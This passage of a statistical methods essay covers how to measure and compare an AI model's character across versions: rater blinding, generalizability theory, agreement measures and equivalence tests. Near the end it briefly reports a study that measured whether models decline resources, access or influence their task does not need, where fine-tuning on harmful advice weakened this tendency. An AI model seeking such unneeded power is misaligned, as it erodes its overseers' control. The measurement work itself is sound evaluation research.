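The next step is to analyse the ratings with and without the raters who guessed correctly. If raters pick the adviser 84% of the time overall and 79% when the correct guessers are excluded, brand recognition can't explain most of the result. Some correct guesses are luck, so it is also worth repeating the analysis with only the confident correct guessers excluded.

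A large drop would be harder to interpret. A rater may recognise the brand from its punctuation and pick the adviser for that reason. Or the rater may recognise the adviser's bluntness and infer the brand from it. In the second case, the correct guess is a sign that the character is recognisable, and excluding the rater would discard some of the best evidence. Drug trials have the same difficulty when patients guess from their improvement that they got the drug.

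Asking about character and brand separately helps show which one a rater has recognised. Loth and colleagues similarly asked who wrote each news fragment and, separately, whether the news was real. Raters of the adviser could say which reply fits the description, which company's model wrote it, and what made them think so. A rater has probably recognised the character if the reason given is "it told her not to rent the server", and the brand if it is "it puts spaces around its dashes".

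Using the same company's model without the character training as the foil is an even better way to tell whether raters recognise the character or the company's usual style, because knowing that style doesn't help them choose between the two models. Researchers who can train models could also give the adviser's character to models from two companies and see whether raters recognise it in both.

### Ordinary users, heavy users and trained raters

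The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of question. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o under the same titles. The four freelancers who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, a $d'$ of about 0.1. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5. The other five often used models for writing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones, a $d'$ of about 3.3.

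The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which included paraphrased ones. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the best performer in a first round, so heavy users in general may do less well. The five were also telling AI writing from human writing, which may be easier than telling one model from another.

Even good raters can fail on an unfamiliar model. One of the five, who had never used Claude, made no false alarms in the GPT-4o round, but in the Claude round caught 80% of the AI articles and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Another caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer model. A rater like that, judging two versions of the adviser, could mistake a change in surface habits for a loss of character.

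For most claims about recognisability, the main raters should be ordinary users of the kind the model serves. Heavy users make a useful second group because they may notice a character that others miss, but they are probably also the hardest to keep blind, since they know the habits of each brand's models. Raters trained with examples and feedback are suited to traits that need a careful definition, such as guardedness. Their scores show what people can learn to notice, so researchers should report them separately from untrained users' scores.

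### Languages and cultures

Raters should judge only languages they know well, and each language needs several raters. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had AI experts judge chat messages in languages they spoke natively or fluently, but got only 11 responses across nine languages. Most languages had only one rater, so the researchers could not separate the effect of a language from how harshly its rater scored, and they treat their results as preliminary.

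In *The detectability paradox*, the same nine medical experts judged 50 reports in each of two languages, which avoids this problem. When bilingual raters are scarce, a few of them can judge both languages while a larger group judges each language.

A reply that seems refreshingly direct to a fluent reader in one country may seem rude to an equally fluent reader in another, and both may be reporting their impressions accurately. A study should therefore recruit raters from the places where people use the model and report bluntness ratings separately for each place, because an average might not describe the raters in any of them.

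### Practice, attention, pay and session length

Raters need some practice before their answers count. Dinç and colleagues gave reviewers written instructions but no practice on sample replies. In the adviser study, each rater could first judge six pairs from the development material and then see the right answers. These pairs should be normalised copies, so that the feedback doesn't teach raters to look for dashes.

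Attention checks should test whether people have read the replies, for example by asking what the user wanted to open (a bakery). They should never require picking the adviser correctly, because excluding people who fail to recognise it would raise the score. *HAL* (2026), which compared how humanlike chatbots seem, let each person take part only once and automatically rejected unusually fast submissions. Russell and colleagues asked for a paragraph of explanation for every article, partly because workers in an earlier study had finished long texts in seconds. Writing a paragraph for every pair would be too slow, but it is practical for one pair in ten.

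Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, or about $15–30 an hour. Paying per item rewards speed, so an hourly rate is safer. A bonus for correct answers would encourage effort, but also encourage people to look for brand cues. The invented study with development and test parts had 114 raters who each judged 30 pairs. At two minutes per pair and $20 an hour, the ratings would cost $2,280, and having new people rate the normalised copies would double that.

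Thirty pairs may be too many for one sitting. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15–20 judgements and fell after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. This evidence is weak because they report no significance test for the decline, and at least three quarters of the participants judged 22 fragments or fewer, so the later part of the curve comes from the minority who kept going. The early rise may not reflect learning, because nearly all the fragments were machine-written and anyone who drifted towards answering "machine" would have improved.

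Guarding against fatigue still takes little effort. Thirty pairs contain 60 replies, so two sessions of 15 pairs on different days would be easier on the raters. Repeating two early pairs near the end of each session, with the positions swapped, would show whether the raters' answers become less consistent as they tire.

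## Turning ratings into a map with known error

Researchers record each score with its reply, rater, prompt and task. To fill a cell of the behavioural map, they average the scores for one version in one task and context. Working out the error of that average is harder, because scores that share a rater or a prompt aren't independent. If researchers treat 200 scores from four people as 200 independent opinions, the map will look much more precise than it is.

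### A rating as a sum of effects

Suppose that several versions of the blunt adviser answer the same prompts in one context, and every rater scores every reply for bluntness from 1 to 7. A simple model treats each score as a sum:

$$X_{vtpr} = \mu + V_v + T_t + P_p + R_r + (VT)_{vt} + (VP)_{vp} + (VR)_{vr} + (TR)_{tr} + (PR)_{pr} + e_{vtpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. $V_v$ is how much blunter version $v$ is than the average version. $T_t$ and $P_p$ are how much task $t$ and prompt $p$ raise or lower scores for every version, and $R_r$ is how much higher or lower than average rater $r$ tends to score. The terms with two letters are interactions. In a version-by-task effect, version 2 might be blunt about money but gentle about essays. In a version-by-rater effect, one rater might find version 2 blunter than everyone else does. The residual, $e$, is whatever variation remains,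 such as that caused by a lapse of attention.

In an invented example, a rater gives version 1's bakery reply a 6 for bluntness, and the overall average is 5.0. The 1-point difference is the sum of six terms. Version 1 is blunter than most (+0.4), advice prompts bring out bluntness (+0.3), and the bakery prompt brings out slightly more than other advice prompts do (+0.2). The rater generally scores low (−0.6), version 1 is especially blunt when giving advice (+0.3), and the residual is +0.4.

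Researchers can't separate these parts in a single score, but they can estimate how much each one varies across the whole set. For the version-by-rater effect, they average each rater's scores for each version and measure how far those averages depart from what the rater's and the version's overall averages predict. Some of the departure is residual noise, so they subtract it. If the mean square (the standard measure of such departures) is 4.6, the residual mean square is 0.60 and there are 40 prompts, the version-by-rater variance is (4.6 − 0.60) / 40 = 0.10. Mixed-model software makes the equivalent estimate when raters have judged different numbers of replies.

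If each version answers each prompt only once, the version-by-prompt variance includes random variation in the model's replies. Researchers can use the repeated replies to some of the prompts to separate this variation from consistent differences in how the versions respond to particular prompts.

Effects without a $V$ cancel out when versions are compared, because every version had the same tasks, prompts and raters. They still affect claims about a single version's level, such as "version 1 scores 5.9", since stricter raters would have given a lower figure. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) describes a hypothetical writing test with three prompts and two raters, where the error variance is 0.09 for comparing people with each other and 0.12 for stating their level.

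### Which extra data would reduce the error most

Generalizability theory uses these variances to plan a study. Researchers first estimate each variance from a pilot, then calculate how much error would remain with other numbers of tasks, prompts and raters. To do this, they divide each variance by the number of conditions the study would average over. The theory's main features were largely complete by 1961, in technical reports that Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam turned into three articles, as Brennan recounts in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*.

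With $n_t$ tasks, $n_p$ prompts in each task and $n_r$ raters, the error variance for comparing versions is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{VT}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{VP}}{n_t n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{VR}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_p n_r}$$

The generalizability coefficient compares this error with the real differences between versions:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_V}{\sigma^2_V + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

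A coefficient of 1 means that the averages contain no error, and 0 means that they contain nothing else.

Suppose a pilot for the adviser gives these invented variances: version 0.40, version by task 0.20, version by prompt 0.15, version by rater 0.10 and residual 0.60. With five tasks, eight prompts in each and four raters, the error variance is

$$\frac{0.20}{5} + \frac{0.15}{40} + \frac{0.10}{4} + \frac{0.60}{160} = 0.0725$$

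and the coefficient is 0.40 / 0.4725, or 0.85. The residual is the largest source of variation in a single score, but it hardly matters here because the study averages it over 160 scores. More than half of the error comes from having only five tasks.

| Design | Scores per version | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 8 prompts each, 4 raters | 160 | 0.0725 | 0.85 |
| Twice as many prompts in each task | 320 | 0.0688 | 0.85 |
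| Twice as many raters | 320 | 0.0581 | 0.87 |
| 10 tasks, 4 prompts each, 4 raters | 160 | 0.0525 | 0.88 |
| 5 tasks, 8 prompts each, 40 raters who judge 4 prompts each | 160 | 0.0500 | 0.89 |

Doubling the number of raters doubles the cost of rating and raises the coefficient to 0.87. Spreading the same 40 prompts over ten tasks raises it to 0.88 with no extra ratings. The design in the last row also needs no extra ratings, because each of the 40 people scores only a tenth of the prompts. Each rater still has to judge every version on those prompts, so that a strict rater lowers all the versions' scores equally. Combining ten tasks with 40 raters would give 0.93.

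The accuracy of these figures depends on the pilot. Five tasks give only a rough estimate of the version-by-task variance, and an estimate of the version variance from two versions is close to useless. Including foils and older versions that answered the same prompts can help by giving the analysis more sources to compare.

### What counts as a repetition

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the consistency of scores over repetitions of a measurement. They point out that no definition of a repetition is correct for every purpose. Researchers have to decide what would change if they did the study again.

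If a repetition of the study would use new tasks, task is a random facet, and the version-by-task variance is part of the error. If it would use the same tasks, task is fixed, and that variance is part of what the researchers want to measure. The same ratings give the adviser a coefficient of 0.85 for tasks in general, with task random, and 0.93 for the five tasks used, with task fixed. Raters are usually a random facet. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for example, treats its raters as a sample from an unlimited supply of interchangeable people.

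*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* shows how much this decision can matter. Thirty students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts. With two prompts of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the language models. A single human rater would need four prompts of each type to reach 0.8.

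Many studies report only how well two raters' scores correlate when they read the same texts. For the human raters, this correlation was 0.750 for stories and 0.850 for emails. When the prompt could change as well as the rater, the coefficients dropped to 0.566 and 0.535. The coefficient for emails dropped further because students' performance depended more on which email they had to answer, so two raters agreeing that a student had written one email well was weaker evidence that the student would write the next one well.

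Ratings of character have the same weakness when raters agree about replies to only one prompt.

Within a cell of the map, the task is fixed, because the cell is about that task. The error then comes from prompts, raters and the residual. Suppose a cell has 200 scores, from four people who each judged the same 50 replies. With the variances above, the 95% margin for comparing versions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{50} + \frac{0.10}{4} + \frac{0.60}{200}} \approx 0.35$$

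Treating the 200 scores as independent would give a margin of only 0.13. If 40 people had each judged five of the replies, the margin would be 0.18. So 200 scores can justify a margin of about 0.2, but not if the same four people gave them all.

### Why a coefficient doesn't transfer between studies

A generalizability coefficient depends on how much the sources differ as well as on how precise the ratings are. Suppose the adviser's versions become more alike and the version variance drops from 0.40 to 0.05. If the error variance stays at 0.0725, the coefficient falls from 0.85 to 0.41, even though the ratings are as precise as before.

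*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in counts of the brands that language models recommend. With five runs of each prompt, the coefficient was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about gifts. These results call for some caution because Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the method, and the first version of the paper reported results from synthetic data, which this version replaces. But the general point follows from the formula.

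A study that compares the adviser with models from other companies will therefore tend to report a higher coefficient than one that compares two releases of the adviser. The standard error is more useful for the map because it is in the same units as the ratings. An error variance of 0.0725 gives a standard error of 0.27 points on the bluntness scale, however similar the versions are.

### Measures of agreement

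Researchers also need to know how far raters agree about individual replies. The intraclass correlation answers this with two or three of the variances already described. It is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from real differences between replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{e}}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between replies. With invented variances of 1.2 for replies, 0.4 for raters and 0.8 for the residual, it is 0.50. Another form leaves out the rater variance, because a rater who scores every reply low still puts the replies in the same order. That form gives 0.60. A paper should state which form it uses, and whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several. In the first form, the average of four raters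 would score 0.80, so an average can be reliable even when individual raters agree only modestly.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe among scores for the same reply, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if they shuffled all the scores among the replies, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It works with missing scores and any number of raters. It also works with both categories and scales, because researchers choose how heavily to weight each disagreement. On a seven-point scale, a 2 against a 6 usually counts as a larger disagreement than a 5 against a 6.

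Correcting for chance matters most for rare traits. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 replies mocks the user, and they agree on 90. If they both find mockery in 45 replies and both find none in another 45, alpha is 0.80. But if they both find none in 90 replies and never agree on a case of mockery, with each finding it in five replies where the other doesn't, alpha is −0.05.

High agreement doesn't make ratings accurate. As Lee and Harris explain, a bias can make a measurement less valid without making it less reliable. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, for example, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with those of expert human observers. Requiring the models to be unanimous made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned.

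### Consistent raters who are wrong

A rater's scores can also agree with each other without being right. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested this with language models as the raters. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and had each one score 189 interviews. The benchmark was each participant's own answers to a standard questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression.

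Most of these raters scored the eight symptoms separately. Lin used Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, to measure how consistently a rater's eight scores rose and fell together. The median was 0.91, which researchers would normally consider excellent. But across raters, Cronbach's alpha had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well they ranked participants who met the questionnaire's threshold for depression above those who didn't. In 86 new interviews, the correlation was −0.06.

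Lin suggests that a model can form one overall impression of a person and apply it evenly to all eight symptoms, whether or not the impression is right. Human raters may do the same because of the halo effect, so closely matching scores for bluntness, impatience and coldness don't necessarily mean that the three traits go together in the adviser.

Consistency partly predicted accuracy in Lin's study. Among raters built on the same model, the median correlation between the two was 0.51 in the first interviews and 0.34 in the new ones. Agreement between a rater's scores under different wordings of the instructions predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.71 across raters. No people rated the interviews, and the largest model had about 21 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to human raters or to the strongest current models.

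### Strict and lenient raters

Rater severity is the tendency to score everything low or high. In Lin's data, it affected total scores more than stable differences between participants did. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation, while those differences explained 10.5%. Two typical raters, one using Qwen2.5 7B and the other Mistral 7B, ranked participants about equally well. But out of 100 people like those in the study, the first would have flagged 24 as likely to be depressed and the second 80.

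Averaging over more raters established participants' ranking much more reliably than their level. With one model, one wording and one answer format, the coefficient was 0.37 for ranking and 0.11 for level. With all 11 models, five wordings and three formats, it rose to 0.85 for ranking but only 0.55 for level.

Lin also tried correcting severity directly, using questionnaire answers from 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold. Among raters that ranked those participants reasonably well, this cut the chance that two raters would reach opposite decisions about the same person from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement arose largely because the raters ranked people differently, which adjusting thresholds cannot fix.

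Differences in severity sometimes account for little of the disagreement between raters. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, scored 600 exam essays with 24 automated systems, and consistent differences in severity between the systems explained less than 0.5% of the variation. The systems' scores differed mostly on particular essays. Gui had trained all the systems on the same examiners' marks, which probably gave them a common scale. After practice on shared examples, human raters might likewise share a scale but still disagree about particular replies.

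In a study of the adviser, rater severity cancels out if every rater judges the same number of replies from each version. When that is impractical, the model can estimate each $R_r$ and subtract it, but only if some raters judge both versions.

### When groups of raters disagree

Some of the version-by-rater variance may reflect real differences between groups of people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement about the quality of conversations was related to raters' identity and culture. Averaging more people's ratings would not remove this kind of disagreement, because each group would keep its own view.

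In the invented example below, two groups of 50 people score the adviser's bluntness. Version 2 uses fewer polite openings than version 1 but makes more jokes. One group notices the drop in polite openings, while the other takes the jokes as a sign of warmth.

| Raters | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.0 | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| Group B | 5.4 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| Everyone | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

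The bottom row suggests that nothing changed, although both groups noticed a substantial change. A developer who relied on that row would be surprised when both groups complained for opposite reasons.

Researchers can find such cases by adding rater group, and its interaction with version, to the statistical model. If group B scores every version and every foil lower by the same amount, the two groups use the scale differently, and a correction for severity is enough. If the gap changes from one version to another, as it does here, the groups perceive the versions differently, and the map needs a separate entry for each group. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the ratings, because someone who tries twenty ways of dividing the raters will probably find one that appears to matter only by chance.

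Raters can also split in ways that don't match any obvious group. If the scores for one reply cluster at 2 and 6, a mean of 4 describes hardly anyone's opinion. Reporting the distribution of scores beside the mean shows the split, and the raters' written explanations may show what each side noticed.

### Putting paired choices on one scale

Recognition data consist of right and wrong answers, so they need a slightly different model. The same sum of effects can predict the log-odds of a correct choice, $\ln[P/(1-P)]$, instead of the score. Researchers then convert the results back into percentages for the map.

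If raters compare many sources in pairs, a Bradley–Terry model can place them all on one scale. Suppose raters see replies from two sources at a time and choose the one that sounds more like the blunt adviser. The model gives each source $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that raters choose $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose raters choose version 1 over a terse foil 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and choose the terse foil over a cheerful one 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1. Under the model the odds multiply, so raters should choose version 1 over the cheerful foil at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. Ten sources make 45 possible pairs, but researchers can estimate all ten strengths from far fewer, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every source. Extra terms in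 the model can account for raters who favour the first reply or who perform worse than others.

Only differences between strengths are meaningful, so researchers usually set one foil's strength at zero and keep that foil in later rounds. The scale is closely related to $d'$, which uses a bell curve instead of Bradley–Terry's log-odds.

The model uses a single scale, which may not be enough to describe character. If raters chose version 1 over the cheerful foil only 65% of the time, the prediction of 82% would be badly wrong. That could happen if the cheerful foil also gives thrifty advice and raters weigh thrift more heavily when neither reply is especially terse. Raters should therefore compare some pairs directly to test the model's predictions. When the predictions fail, reporting the pairs separately is better than forcing them onto one scale.

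### Cells with few ratings

Some cells will have very few scores, perhaps because bilingual raters were scarce or the model rarely used a tool. An average of only five scores can be far from the true value by chance. Leaving the cell blank discards those scores, and replacing their average with the overall average ignores any difference the task makes.

Partial pooling is a compromise. The estimate for a cell is a weighted average of its own mean, $\bar{x}$, and the value $m_0$ that the rest of the map would predict for it:

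$$\hat{m} = w\bar{x} + (1-w)m_0, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the cells' true values around their predicted values, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score within a cell, and $n$ is the number of independent scores. For the adviser, $\tau^2$ is the version-by-task variance of 0.20, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.85.

Suppose the rest of the map predicts a bluntness of 5.6 for version 2 in trip planning, but the five scores in that cell average 3.0. If each score came from a different rater and prompt, $w$ is 0.54 and the pooled estimate is 4.2. With 200 such scores, $w$ would be 0.98 and the estimate 3.1, almost the same as the cell's own mean.

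Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can make a real loss look smaller. If version 2 really has stopped being blunt when it plans trips, the raw mean of 3.0 is right and the pooled estimate of 4.2 is misleading. The map should therefore show the raw mean and the number of scores beside the pooled estimate. A cell with few scores and a raw mean this far from its prediction is also the best place to collect the next hundred ratings.

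### How to read the finished map

A model's average recognition score can be high even if its character disappears in one task, as in the earlier map of the adviser. Scores of 88%, 87%, 89%, 86% and 50% average 80%, although raters in the fifth task do no better than chance at telling the model from its foil.

An average over traits can also hide a loss in one of them. Huang and colleagues scored conversations about emotional support on nine traits, each from 1 to 10. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average of all nine fell by only 0.32, mostly because of that one trait. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score by 3.46 points, so the model could still hold back but didn't by default. The scores came from automated judges that agreed only weakly with human raters, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

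The lowest of many cells is low partly by chance, so it may not show a weakness in the model. If a model's true recognisability were 80% in all of 12 cells, with 200 independent judgements in each, the lowest cell would come out at about 75% on average. A cell at 50% is far below that, though the cause may be a similar foil or a task that leaves little room for character, rather than a lost trait. A cell at 74% may need fresh ratings before anyone acts on it.

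Each cell needs its own margin of error, because precision can vary across the map. Gui divided the essays into three groups by how varied and unpredictable their wording was. The scores had a dependability of 0.88 for the most predictable essays and 0.84 for the least, where 1 is perfect. The difference was small, and its 95% interval just included zero when the essays were grouped another way, but the least predictable essays would still need more scorers to reach the same target dependability. In the adviser's map, raters might agree closely about advice and much less about fiction, where a blunt line could reflect the model's own character or that of someone in the story.

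## Comparing model versions

A behavioural map has a column for each version. A difference between two columns may mean that the model has changed, or it may come from stricter raters, harder prompts or chance. Researchers can rule out most of these other explanations, but they have to start before the company withdraws the old version.

### Storing replies while a version is still available

Companies sometimes withdraw a model with little warning. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o about a day later after users protested. Different hosts also retire the same model at different times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic stopped serving on 20 April 2026 but Amazon's cloud platform listed until 10 September. A second host can give researchers a few more months,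 though it may add its own content filter or run the model at a different numerical precision.

Storing replies is safer, because a model version may later become unavailable. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that the researchers could no longer run. Arena's operators had published the experimental version's replies to users, so the researchers gave the same prompts to the public version.

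Researchers studying the blunt adviser should save every reply from each version and foil, along with the prompt, any earlier messages, the system prompt, the settings and the date. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) treats the model version, request settings and date as parts of the system under study. Full replies are more useful than scores alone because researchers can apply a better measure to them later.

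### Rating old and new replies together

When version 2 of a model is released, researchers give it the same prompts as version 1 and pool both versions' replies in random order under new codes. The same people then rate all the replies. If researchers instead compared ratings of version 1 from March with ratings of version 2 from September, they couldn't separate a change in the model from a change in the raters. People who had spent the summer using curt chatbots might rate version 2 as less blunt than version 1 even if the two behaved the same.

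Rating every old reply again becomes expensive as versions accumulate. A cheaper way to detect changes in the raters is an anchor set, a fixed group of stored replies that people rate in every round. For the adviser, it might contain 40 replies ranging from very gentle to very blunt, including some from foils. For recognition, each anchor would pair an adviser reply with a foil.

Suppose the 40 anchor replies average 5.0 for bluntness in March and 4.7 in September. The replies are identical, so the September raters score about 0.3 lower. If version 3 scores 5.5 in September, it would have scored about 5.8 in March. If the change in score varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.8, this correction has a standard error of 0.8/√40, or about 0.13, before allowing for differences between the two groups of raters.

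The correction also assumes that raters have shifted by the same amount everywhere on the scale. If scores for the blunt anchors fell by 0.6 and scores for the gentle ones didn't change, adding 0.3 to every score would be wrong for both kinds of reply. The two versions of most interest are therefore best rated side by side, with anchors used to connect them to older rounds. A rater shouldn't see the same anchor in two rounds, since they may remember their earlier answer.

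### Pairing versions on the same prompts

Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer. For each prompt, researchers subtract one version's recognition score from the other's, with the same stored foil reply in both pairs. Much of the effect of a hard prompt then cancels. If the scores vary between prompts with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the differences is

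$$\sigma_D = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If each version's ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the correlation between versions is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference, $\sigma_D$, is also 30 points. If researchers used separate prompts for each version, the correlation would be zero and $\sigma_D$ would be 42 points, so they would need twice as many prompts for the same precision.

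An unlucky reply from version 1 can still distort the difference for its prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, reduced this problem by sampling the original model twice for every prompt and comparing each altered model with the average of the two. In a pilot with only one original reply, about half the variance in an altered model's scores was shared by all the altered models, because a weak original reply made every alternative look good. With two, the shared portion fell to 12%. A second sample of version 1 would similarly help when comparing the adviser with several successors.

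### The null test

Researchers can also run a null test by comparing two samples from version 1. Both samples come from the same model, so the true difference is zero, and any difference the researchers measure is noise or a fault in the study. Even a biased judge should rate the two samples the same on average, because its bias applies equally to both.

Kaplan's study of optimizations used an automated judge to score the quality of replies from 1 to 7. Across 220 prompts, the average score difference between two samples from the unmodified model was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

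*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapted the method to measure changes in how models tend to behave. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would decline resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. An automated classifier labelled the replies. Kaplan tested 40 configurations of two small open models twice each. A typical difference between the two samples was about 3 percentage points, but the differences averaged only 0.6 points, presumably because positive and negative ones partly cancelled. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone.

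For the adviser, researchers would put both samples of version 1 into the pool as if they came from different versions. If raters picked the adviser in 78% of one sample's pairs and 66% of the other's, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, the researchers should look for a mistake before comparing any versions. Perhaps the two samples went to different raters, or the analysis treated ratings from one person as independent. The difference could also be due to chance, since one in 20 of these tests will fail even when the method is sound.

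A study with very few ratings will pass the null test easily, because its intervals are wide enough to include almost any value. Studies therefore also need a positive control, a comparison in which researchers know that the model has changed. For the adviser, they could tell version 1 to be gentle in a system prompt and check that the bluntness ratings drop. Kaplan's study of optimizations included two shortcuts that had lowered quality in earlier tests. The judge detected both and ranked them correctly, though the losses were about twice as large as predicted.

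Two samples taken on one server may also understate the noise between versions whose replies were collected at different times. In the drift study, results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. This is weak evidence of a real difference between the instances, because the difference was no longer statistically clear after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. But where both versions are still available, collecting their replies in the same period is an easy precaution.

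### The smallest change a study can detect

Before collecting ratings, researchers should work out how large a change they could expect to find. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a study would detect 80% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. It equals 2.8 standard errors:

$$\text{MDC} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 2.8\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

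Here $n$ is the number of prompts. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. A study has a 50% chance of detecting a true change of exactly that size, and the extra 0.84 standard errors raise the chance to 80%. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many prompts.

In Kaplan's drift study, 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it about 85% or 63% of the time, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 questions. Percentages near 100 vary less from question to question, so small changes are easier to detect there than in recognition scores in the 70s.

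Suppose that raters recognise version 1 of the adviser in 78% of pairs and version 2 in 71%, over 60 paired prompts, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. These figures are invented. The standard error is 30/√60, or 3.9 points, and the 95% interval for the fall is

$$7 \pm 1.96 \times 3.87 \approx -0.6 \text{ to } 14.6$$

The interval includes zero, so the study hasn't shown a change. It also includes a fall of 14 points, which a developer would want to know about. The minimum detectable change was about 10.8 points, so the study was likely to miss a fall of 7. Detecting a change of 5 points would take (2.8 × 30 / 5)², or about 283 prompts.

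More raters per prompt would also help, but less efficiently. If five people judge each version on each prompt, random variation in their judgements accounts for roughly 55% of the variance in these differences. Using ten people would reduce the number of prompts needed to about 205, but increase the number of judgements from 2,830 to about 4,100. In Kaplan's study, the classifier contributed only 2–16% of the noise, so improving it would have achieved even less. Human judgements are noisier than the classifier's, so researchers can't assume that 30 questions would give them the same precision.

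Comparing the versions in every cell of a map raises the chance of a false positive. With 12 independent cells and no real changes, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Researchers can name the most important cells before the study, or collect fresh ratings for any cell that appears to have changed.

### Showing that a character has stayed the same

A developer who wants to show that an update didn't change a model's character can't rely on the lack of a significant difference, since a tiny study would nearly always find none. The developer needs an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance on the largest change that would be too small to matter, and conclude that the character stayed the same only if the data rule out anything larger.

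Researchers check whether the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within the chosen bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests, one against a large fall and one against a large rise, each at the 5% level. Suppose a change of 5 points in the adviser's recognisability would be too small to matter. The invented results below all use a standard deviation of 30 points.

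| Fall in recognition | Prompts | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | −0.6 to 14.6 | 0.6 to 13.4 | Neither a change nor sameness within 5 points |
| 7 | 283 | 3.5 to 10.5 | 4.1 to 9.9 | Recognition fell |
| 1 | 283 | −2.5 to 4.5 | −1.9 to 3.9 | The same within 5 points |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Recognition fell, but by less than 5 points |

Showing that two versions score within 5 points of each other can take more data than detecting a change. An 80% chance of showing this takes about 309 prompts if the versions are identical, and about 620 if the newer one's true score is 2 points lower.

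Researchers who haven't chosen a bound can report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which is ±13.4 points in the first row. Readers can then decide whether that range is small enough. But the researchers shouldn't choose a bound after seeing the result and present it as planned. Kaplan fixed a bound of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the study of optimizations, whereas the drift study's reference bounds were chosen afterwards, as Kaplan acknowledges.

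Averages can also hide a change between model versions. In a preliminary run of the drift study, training on harmful medical advice had no clear effect on the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval for the change from −8.2 to 2.4. But the score for declining unneeded resources fell by about 18 points.

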